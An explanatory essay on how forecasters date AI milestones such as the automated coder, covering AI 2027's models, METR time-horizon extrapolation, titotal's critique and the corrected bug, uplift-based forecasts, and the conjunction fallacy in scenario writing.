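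### Money, computing power and politics

Company revenue is a better public milestone than most because customers have to pay money for the product. Companies announce it and journalists report it, usually as an annualised figure, which is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario while several measures of AI ability ran behind it. High revenue can therefore occur even if AI progress is fairly slow, because businesses may find many uses for AI that isn't close to automating research. A company's valuation is even less direct evidence, since it includes investors' guesses about the same future that the scenario predicts.

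Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is hard to verify despite its apparent precision, because companies often keep it secret and outside groups such as Epoch AI have to estimate it. When the *AI 2027* team graded their predictions for 2025, they guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February, but they couldn't rule one out. Compute is also an input, and compute figures alone can't settle what abilities a given amount produces, which the team said was the source of most of their uncertainty about timelines. Seven of their 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result.

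Public opinion matters because it affects what governments will do, and it is polled often, but forecasters still have to choose which question to track. The *AI 2027* team used one survey to measure public attention to AI, and it became their biggest predictive error. By the summer of 2026 that survey had shown no progress, although AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, and the team wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may have been right about public attention despite the survey result, but a forecaster who says this only afterwards can explain away almost any miss. It would have been safer to name two or three differently worded questions in advance and count the milestone as reached if most of them moved.

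Government actions have the opposite weakness. A law or treaty has a date that nobody disputes, but politics affects it at least as much as AI does. A new president might regulate AI heavily even if progress is slow, or ignore it even if progress is fast. Some actions are also secret. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings its leading AI companies together in mid-2026. The authors later judged that this had not happened, but only because they "probably would have heard by now". Security levels were also hard to grade. In the scenario, the leading company can protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The security standard didn't mention AI agents, and by 2026 the authors weren't sure how to count them.

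### The ladder from coding to superintelligence

The measures above mostly help to date a smaller number of large steps. In *AI 2027* and the team's later models these are:

| Step | What AI has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated coder (AC) | Be useful enough that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
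| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Be good enough that a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Do much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

In its later forecasts, the team replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, a somewhat less demanding milestone. The team uses TED-AI as its working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

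Coding comes first because the team is mainly interested in when AI will start to automate its own development. Lifland told AXRP that progress may become very fast once AI research is automated, so the date of that step affects every later date. Coding is also the best-measured part of research. The team separately forecasts what researchers call taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running.

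The definitions of AC and SAR are based on what a company would rather give up, because it is hard to agree on a list of tasks. Suppose AI can do 95% of a company's coding tasks. The company hardly needs its engineers if the other 5% are trivial, but it can't do without them if those tasks include finding the errors that ruin a training run. The percentage is the same in both cases, but a company that had to choose would weigh each task by its importance. The definitions also don't depend on a particular benchmark, which might be outdated by the time the milestone is reached. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the choice in terms of laying off every human engineer.

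The definition makes clear what the forecasters mean, but it gives outsiders little to observe, because no company has to make this choice. A company will normally keep both, and its executives may not know which they would give up, or may not want to say. The answer could also depend on how many chips the company has. One with plenty could run thousands of AI engineers, while another with the same model but far fewer chips might still prefer its people. Lifland told AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI would need to be, and his team isn't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They find uplift easier to connect to it. In the simplest version of their model, Kokotajlo puts AC at the point where AI makes coding about 20 times faster, so people can estimate the speedup along the way.

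### Working back from Anthropic's prediction

A forecaster can also choose milestones by working backward from a prediction to what would have to happen first. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had written of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the autumn of 2025 Greenblatt set out to make the prediction precise enough to test before the predicted date.

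He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could automate AI research almost completely, along with nearly all the remote work of a typical scientific company and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as false. Anthropic hadn't given a probability, and its wording varied between "expect" and "could", so he assumed it meant about 50%.

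Greenblatt then kept the order of events in *AI 2027* but compressed the schedule to reach powerful AI in March 2027. The scenario reaches something like powerful AI in September 2027, and he judged that the real world in October 2025 was about where the scenario had been in June 2025. He therefore had to fit 27 months of the scenario into 17 months, so he shortened the intervals to roughly 60% of their length. The superhuman coder comes six months before powerful AI in the scenario and three and a half months before it in his version, near the end of 2026. He filled in the earlier dates by assuming smooth progress that sped up over time.

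| Date | What would have to be true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Research engineers work about 1.3 times as fast with AI | Greenblatt thought the real figure was somewhat lower |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at a day's engineering work | The 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours on METR's tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at two weeks' work | Anthropic's staff had reported 4x for coding in April, but Kokotajlo's estimate that summer was 2x; METR could no longer measure reliably above 16 hours |
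| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at work that takes many months | METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about a work week |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No sign of this by early December |

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. METR's trend at the time implied a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he expected AI to do worse on a company's real work than on METR's tasks. He also thought that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happened perhaps once a decade. He forecast that December 2026 would look roughly like the table's entry for March 2026.

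Whether progress kept up with the backward timeline in March depends on how one converts METR's figures. Greenblatt suggested halving them to account for the difference between test tasks and real work inside a company, which reduces Opus 4.6's 12 hours to six. That is close to a working day, and it would mean that AI nearly reached his year-end forecast nine months early. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal figures suggests a much slower pace. He found a ratio of 33 at 80% success. If a similar ratio applied at 50%, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would shrink to under half an hour, and halving METR's figures would be far too small a reduction. Under either conversion, September's milestone was badly missed.

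The overall pace of AI research suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimates a speedup of about 2x at Anthropic. If that is right, the speedup was well above Greenblatt's forecast, even though AI clearly hadn't taken over engineering. A forecaster who tracked only task length could therefore have concluded that Anthropic's prediction was failing and missed how much research had sped up.

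The best part of Greenblatt's exercise may be that he said beforehand what he would conclude from different results. If June's milestones had come true, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from about 6% to perhaps 15%. This implies he thought those events were a little less than three times as likely if powerful AI was coming by then as they would be otherwise. The ratio seems low for such dramatic events. One possible reason is that he expected powerful AI this soon to need a breakthrough. The breakthrough might come after June, and a timeline built on smooth progress wouldn't help predict it.

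He had also written that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the backward timeline required, he would shorten his own timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its. That case seems closest to what happened.

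## Turning trends into dates

Greenblatt started from a predicted date and asked what would have to happen before it. A timelines model instead starts from today's measurements and derives a date. Lifland and Jurkovic built theirs for *AI 2027* by extrapolating METR's time horizon and deciding how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. The forecast date is when the extrapolated curve reaches that length.

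Forecasters can agree on a trend and still disagree about the level it must reach. Lifland and Jurkovic both used the stricter 80% time horizon, which stood at about 15 minutes in early 2025. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about a month and a half, while Lifland put the requirement at ten years. Lifland set a high requirement because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

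The model then adjusted the date by adding time for the AI to become fast and cheap. It also included a speed-up in progress as AI took over more of the research, which later caused most of the problems.

Their other model, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI reaches the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds the time needed to go from that AI to one that can handle real work at a leading company. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 because of the argument behind this model, according to the AI Futures Project.

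### Exponential and superexponential growth

The simplest way to extend the trend is to assume exponential growth, in which the time horizon always takes the same number of months to double. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours today and the milestone needs 2,000 hours, about one working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). If each doubling takes four months, the milestone is about 28 months away.

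Superexponential growth is anything faster than this, so the word covers endless different curves. Lifland and Jurkovic chose one in which each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The total time for n doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

For seven doublings this comes to about 21 months, seven months less than with exponential growth. The difference gets much larger for longer time horizons. As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4/0.1 = 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months and the time horizon becomes infinite at that point.

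| Time horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | Months if every doubling takes 4 | Months if each takes 0.9 of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (1 working year) | 7.0 | 28 | 21 |
| 20,000 hours (10 working years) | 10.3 | 41 | 26 |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 13.6 | 54 | 30 |
| Infinite | – | never | 40 |

Raising the requirement from one working year to a hundred delays the exponential forecast by more than two years, but the superexponential one by less than ten months. A forecaster who believes in the superexponential curve therefore doesn't need to set the requirement very precisely. The factor of 0.9 matters much more. If it is 0.95 instead, the time horizon becomes infinite after 80 months rather than 40, and if it is 0.85, after less than 27.

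In these models, the curve depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Lifland said on AXRP that AI companies can't keep increasing their spending and staff at recent rates, so without much automation the same amount of progress would take longer in the 2030s. AI that helps with research speeds progress up, so a time horizon that grows exponentially with effective compute can still grow faster than exponentially over the years.

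### Why the doublings might get faster

The main argument for superexponential growth is that some future AI will be better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its success rate would stay above 80% however long the task was, so its 80% time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, growth has to become superexponential at some point. METR's researchers also made this argument in the paper that introduced the time horizon.

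Whether an AI can have an infinite time horizon depends on how task length is measured. METR uses the time a person takes, so the AI only has to keep up with people. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* adds that the AI must finish as quickly as the person and use no more than a proportionate share of computing power, so a longer task also gives the AI more time. If length were measured in steps, there would always be a task with too many for the AI.

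Lifland tested the idea by imagining human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal. In the time allowed for one attempt, they could make 100. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. That is enough for an infinite 80% time horizon if the coders can tell when an attempt has worked and the odds for each attempt don't get much worse on longer tasks. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a team that misunderstands a ten-year project on its first attempt may well misunderstand it on the next 99. Lifland still gave some weight to the possibility that success eventually falls below 80% on extremely long tasks.

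He also argued that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take planning better and getting better at noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills help at every step of a long task and carry over to other long tasks, so a small improvement in them could extend the time horizon a lot.

To put a number on this, Lifland first estimated how hard various increases would be, then checked what his estimates implied for the model. His estimates for going from one to four hours and from one to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 0.93 times as hard as the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 0.7. The model used a single factor, so it could not match both. Lifland chose a median of 0.92 for the next version, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

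Both arguments are much stronger for tasks that take years than for the few-hour tasks METR can measure. Growth could remain exponential for a long time and speed up only near the end. Lifland thought such a sudden change unlikely. He expected that an early sign of it would be success rates falling less steeply as tasks get longer, but he told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet.

The faster growth since 2024 doesn't settle the question either. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo gave two reasons to doubt that this was the start of superexponential growth. Scores on other benchmarks had sped up too, although nothing in the theory implied that they would. Companies had also begun to put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They couldn't keep increasing that computing power at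 the same rate once reinforcement learning made up most of their training.

The case for superexponential growth rests mainly on theory. In the April 2025 model, Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% probability each and slower growth 10%, partly because many people disagreed with him. He later raised the probability of superexponential growth to 90%.

### titotal's critique

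In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model and its code. One of the main objections was that the past data fit many different futures. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, each with three adjustable numbers. One curve gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave one of a few months. The team agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it "would have been very at home on our own blog".

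titotal also pointed out a strange property of the superexponential curve. The date when the time horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by one minus the factor, as in 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Today's time horizon doesn't appear in this formula. An AI that could only do tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that could do tasks of 15 minutes.

The team replied that anyone who changes the starting time horizon should also change the first doubling time, because they thought the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Suppose that the doubling from 15 minutes takes five months, and that each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. The time horizon then becomes infinite after 50 months. An AI with a time horizon of one millisecond is about 20 doublings further back, so its first doubling would have to take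 around 41 months, and its time horizon would become infinite after about 34 years. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the forecast depends on the present doubling time, which is quite uncertain in METR's data.

titotal also asked what would cause the jumps. With the model's median settings, an AI's time horizon would at one stage rise from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, which is too short a time to add much computing power or train a new AI. The original model did not really explain what else could improve so much. In August 2026 the team changed their newer model to allow for the training needed to put better algorithms to use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

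#### What the authors corrected

The most consequential mistake appeared when titotal ran the model backwards, a check that forecasters call a backcast. A sensible model of the future should also give roughly correct values for the past, but this one implied that research in earlier years was slower than it would have been without AI.

The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the research speed-up between the present (1.1x) and the superhuman coder (8.5x). At the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two speed-ups, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Lifland had meant to subtract one from each speed-up, take the geometric mean, and then add one back, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. So the published model greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing this bug alone moved the median date by nine months.

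The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections, the median from the time horizon model with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal found that a widely shared graph of the predicted time horizon did not come from the model, either. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve and run out of time to replace it. The team later discovered that this curve had its own bug and rose too quickly in 2025. Alexander and Kokotajlo had meanwhile pointed to new AI models that landed near it as modest evidence for the forecast. The team apologised, but argued that they had understated their case, because the new results would have been even further ahead of a curve from the real model. They were probably right about the direction. But people who checked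 the graph against new results thought they were testing the forecast, and they weren't.

The team also accepted criticism of how they had combined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. They had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but then used their own estimates of when AI would reach the top instead of the curve's date. They defended using judgment here but made the write-up clearer.

#### What they rejected

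The authors disagreed that they had given superexponential growth too much weight. They agreed that their original reasoning was underdeveloped, but after more thought they believed 45% was too low. They also put less weight on backcasts than titotal did, because the data came from a few noisy measurements on three different sets of tasks. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better, but they admitted this was largely luck because they had not run the check before publication.

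The deeper disagreement was about whether a model this weak is worth using. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good record against data before anyone based life decisions on it, and thought this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

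The team answered that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AI because forecasts of it are speculative is in effect assuming that it won't change legal work for a long time. "Extreme uncertainty" is also too vague to act on, because it could mean giving equal probability to each of the next 1,000 years or taking seriously the executives who expect AGI within a few years.

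The forecasters have the better argument about whether to publish the model. titotal could find the interpolation bug because the code was public, whereas an intuitive estimate has no code to check. But titotal was right to warn against trusting the result, since the corrections added 27 months to a predicted wait of 28 months. Lifland's own median of 2030 was later than the model's, which partly protected him from these mistakes, but readers who saw only the model's dates had no such protection.

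### Why the next model gave later dates

In December 2025 the team replaced both models with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which covers the period from the present to superintelligence. It still uses METR's trend to estimate when coding will be fully automated. It then estimates how quickly AI improves at research taste, and how much faster AI research goes as a result.

With every input set to Lifland's median and superexponential growth, the old time horizon model had reached the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one reached it in December 2031. AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

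| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year item had two causes. First, the old model gave AI a larger speed-up in the years before the superhuman coder than the new one did, partly because of the bug that titotal's backcasts exposed. Second, the team made a mistake in the old model that they didn't notice when they built it. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted, but the gain would shrink as the easy discoveries ran out. Lifland told AXRP that an AI that could speed up today's research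 a million times would achieve almost nothing if algorithms were already close to the best possible.

Suppose a company's research effort doubles every year, and AI then makes all its researchers permanently twice as fast. The old model wrongly implies that the company's software would improve at double speed forever. With diminishing returns, the company would get about a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been, then go back to improving at its old rate. To keep accelerating, it would need AI that kept making its researchers faster.

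In the new model, the speed of the takeoff after coding is automated depends mostly on two numbers. The first is how much research productivity rises, through better taste, when software gets ten times as efficient. The second is how much more accumulated research the next tenfold gain needs. If productivity grows by a larger factor than the research needed, each improvement comes faster than the last, even with no new chips. In Lifland's median case, productivity grew by a smaller factor, and each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. But in 38% of his simulations, the doublings got faster.

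These changes moved the team's dates more than any news about AI did. Slower growth in the 80% time horizon accounted for only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift. Someone who saw only the later dates could easily have mistaken them for a sign that AI progress had been disappointing.

The new model was still very sensitive to its inputs. When Kokotajlo switched from superexponential to exponential growth and changed nothing else, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date moved up to 2030.

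By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With exponential growth, the lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, and the faster doubling shortens the whole remaining wait by more than a quarter. Along with some smaller changes, these revisions moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change to the requirement is harder to check, because METR can roughly measure a doubling time but no measurement shows that an automated coder needs a time horizon of one year rather than three.

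### Dating the automated coder from uplift

This problem led the team to look for an indicator whose required level people could agree on more easily. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they chose coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they tracked uplift minus one, the extra speed, and assumed that it doubles at a steady rate. The method needs three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were:

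- uplift now: 2x
- uplift at the automated coder: 20x
- time for uplift minus one to double: 5 months

The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings | Months | Automated coder arrives |
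|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Automated coder needs 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Automated coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required level affects the date much less here than it does with time horizons. It was 32x in the team's full model, and Kokotajlo guessed 20x because companies can also use AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. Choosing between those figures changes the date by less than four months, whereas choosing between one working year and a hundred changed it by 26 months with exponential growth in time horizons.

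The doubling time has the largest effect on the date. If today's extra speed is half what Kokotajlo thinks, the automated coder arrives one doubling later, a delay of five months. If the doubling time is twice what he thinks, the delay is 21 months.

The doubling time also has some of the weakest evidence. It comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The speedup beyond 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, or a doubling about every two months. But the later survey followed the arrival of Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend, so the team lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress felt slower.

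If the staff always exaggerate the extra speed threefold, their answers still double as often as the true figure does, so the bias doesn't affect the doubling time. A growing bias would affect it, and some of the reported increase could have come from programmers becoming more enthusiastic about AI between the surveys without working any faster.

Errors in several inputs can also add up. Taking the staff surveys at face value means using 4x and 3.5 months, which gives May 2027. Using 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, and requiring 32x gives August 2030. Although the method doesn't make the inputs any less uncertain, it is simple enough that two people who disagree can see which input is responsible, which is an advantage over the earlier models.

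The full model uses uplift slightly differently. A forecaster enters today's uplift and its current doubling time, and the model calculates the level of AI ability at which a company could do without human coders. In the model, growth also speeds up somewhat as full automation approaches, because AI is doing more of the research.

### Revenue, and combining the methods

The team's other new indicator was the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

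Linking revenue to ability instead of to the calendar lets the forecast slow down if companies build fewer data centres. The team didn't expect tenfold annual growth to last, and used five to seven times a year as their median for the current rate. A twentyfold rise in revenue would take about 20 months if revenue grew sixfold a year, and 26 months if it grew fourfold. The required revenue is also hard to guess, because the definition of an automated coder doesn't involve sales.

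An earlier, cruder version avoided that question by extrapolating revenue until it was comparable to the world economy. In December 2025 the leading companies were together earning about $20 billion a year, and that figure was multiplying by 4.1 each year. At that rate they would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The team gave this some weight as a rough guide to when AGI would arrive, but noted that growth in every other fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off.

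For the August forecast, each author gave the three methods different weights, with the most on uplift. If a forecaster gives uplift a weight of 60%, then 60% of the simulated futures use uplift to set the level of ability needed, and the others use time horizon or revenue. The combined median is the date by which half of all these futures have an automated coder. Mixing the methods this way keeps their disagreement in the final range, whereas averaging the three dates would hide it.

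Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and they share projections of computing power and an account of how AI speeds up research. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might have unintentionally steered towards their existing views. Within three months, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a speed-up in AI progress that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance.

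The authors also disagreed, despite using the same model. In August, their final median forecasts for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead, who was forecasting with the team for the first time, and January 2030 for Lifland. All these dates assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, without any deliberate slowdown. The team hadn't made this clear in earlier forecasts, and some members had made different assumptions.

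### Why medians do not add

A scenario needs dates for several milestones, and it is tempting to take the gaps between them from the medians. This can go badly wrong. Lifland's median gap between the automated coder and TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was about 1.25 years. Yet his medians for the two milestones were three years apart. There is no mistake in this, as an invented example with five equally likely futures shows:

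| Future | Automated coder | Gap in years | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 1 | 2028 |
| B | 2028 | 5 | 2033 |
| C | 2030 | 1 | 2031 |
| D | 2035 | 10 | 2045 |
| E | 2045 | 1 | 2046 |
| **Median** | **2030** | **1** | **2033** |

Three of the five futures have a gap of one year, so the median gap is one year. But the median date for the automated coder comes from future C, while the median date for TED-AI comes from future B, where coding was automated early and the next step took five years. Subtracting one median date from the other therefore compares two different futures. With averages, the difference between the dates equals the average gap. The average date for the automated coder is 2033, and the average date for TED-AI is 3.6 years later.

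The effect is common in AI forecasts because their distributions have long tails. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, two and a half years before his median, and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070, four decades after his median. AI Futures Project told a reader that the tail is long partly because computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years of its model. Gaps between milestones are also skewed, because a gap of about a year can shrink by no more than a year but can grow by ten.

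How much the medians mislead depends on whether a later automated coder tends to be followed by a longer gap. If it always were, the same future would be the median for the wait, the gap and the total, so the medians would add up. Lifland thinks there is some tendency in this direction, because if coding turns out to be easy to automate, the steps after it will probably also need less computing power and fewer new ideas. Kokotajlo was less sure, because if the automated coder comes late, companies will have built up a huge stock of chips by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

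Someone writing a scenario with an automated coder in early 2027 should therefore take the gap from the simulated futures in which the coder arrives then, rather than using three years or 1.25 years. In the team's model, those futures have faster takeoffs than usual. In Lifland's December 2025 simulations, improvements in research taste sped up at least as sharply as in the original *AI 2027* takeoff model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027.

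## Stating uncertainty so that one story is not read as one prediction

The simulations behind a forecast can put the arrival of the automated coder anywhere from next year to the 2070s, but in a story it arrives in one particular month. Readers then have to guess how likely the author thinks that story is, and they tend to guess too high.

If a scenario has ten independent details and its author is 80% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance is higher if the details tend to be true together, but it can never exceed 80%, because a whole story can't be likelier than any one of its parts. Many people intuitively judge the whole story to be likelier.

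### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. A different group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. Every future with both events also contains the suspension, so the invasion can't make the forecast more likely. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

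The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They thought adding a cause made a scenario especially persuasive because people judge how likely the effect would be given the cause, and forget to ask how likely the cause is.

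No forecaster saw both versions, so those who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, and the others may have had reason to go higher once someone reminded them. The first group's mistake would then be overlooking a path to the suspension. A scenario can help by including such a path. A reader who learns of one should raise the total probability of the outcome, by any path, but must still give the particular story a lower probability than that total.

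Another possibility is that people take "probable" to mean something like "makes a good story". Tversky and Kahneman checked this with a bet that avoided the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the front. Anyone who won with the longer sequence would also have won with the shorter one. Of the students who played for real money, 65% still chose the longer one, whose share of green was closer to the die's.

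Asking for counts instead of percentages reduced the error. In one version of a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error, and this fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster might therefore do better to write "about 11 futures in 100" than "11%". This is easy to try, but it may help less with AI scenarios, because the next three years of AI are much harder to picture than a health survey.

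Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason was that a scenario favours success through a chain of likely steps over failure, which can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

If readers give one story too much weight, one remedy is to write several. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tried something close to this with experts whose forecasts he had been collecting for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He borrowed two labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes were normally the better forecasters.

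Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities for this simple question added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided the possible outcomes into many smaller scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony. When the experts gave a probability to each, the average total rose to 1.58. Foxes, who were usually better at forecasting, were affected more, with an average total of 2.09.

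Imagining a scenario made it seem likelier, and *Expert Political Judgment* reports that this effect was larger for experts than for well-informed outsiders. It was also larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and it grew with the amount of detail. This is worrying for people who write long scenarios about rapid change in their own field.

Tetlock resolved the contradiction by making the experts adjust their probabilities until they added up to 100%, but this doesn't necessarily restore the original forecast. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada will break up. She then considers six ways it might break up and gives each 10%, for a total of 60%. She also considers three ways it might stay together and gives each 30%, for a total of 90%. Her probabilities now add up to 150%. Dividing them all by 1.5 corrects the total, but leaves the chance of a breakup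 at 40%, twice her original forecast.

Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs mostly went back to their earlier forecasts, but foxes moved towards the proportions they had produced in the exercise. Collins reports that the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. LeCompte describes the evidence that scenario exercises harm accuracy as limited, so it isn't a reason to give them up. But it would be sensible to write down a probability before starting the story. If the probability has risen by the end, the forecaster can ask what new fact or argument justifies the rise.

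Kokotajlo and Lifland spent more than a year on the story in *AI 2027*, and it is hard to tell whether this affected their forecasts. According to AI Futures Project, in the 15 months after work on the first draft began, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by one year and Lifland's moved earlier by seven. Lifland attributed much of his change to early model results and benchmark scores, but he also mentioned spending time around people with shorter timelines.

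### The year in the title

Many people knew *AI 2027* only by its title. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in the scenario's first footnote that 2027 was closer to their mode than to their medians. The footnote was attached to the sentence where they called the story their "best guess", so a reader who skipped it would naturally have taken 2027 for the year the authors expected.

The most likely story tends to finish earlier than the forecast behind it. Imagine a project that takes four months if nothing goes wrong, with ten steps that each have a 20% chance of causing a one-month delay. The most likely course of events has no delays, but the chance of finishing in four months is only 0.8¹⁰, the same 11% as before, and the median is six months. A step-by-step description of the project would therefore show it taking four months, even though someone who had to promise a date would choose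 six months or more. Most people treat a year in a title as a promised date and feel entitled to criticize the forecast once that year has passed.

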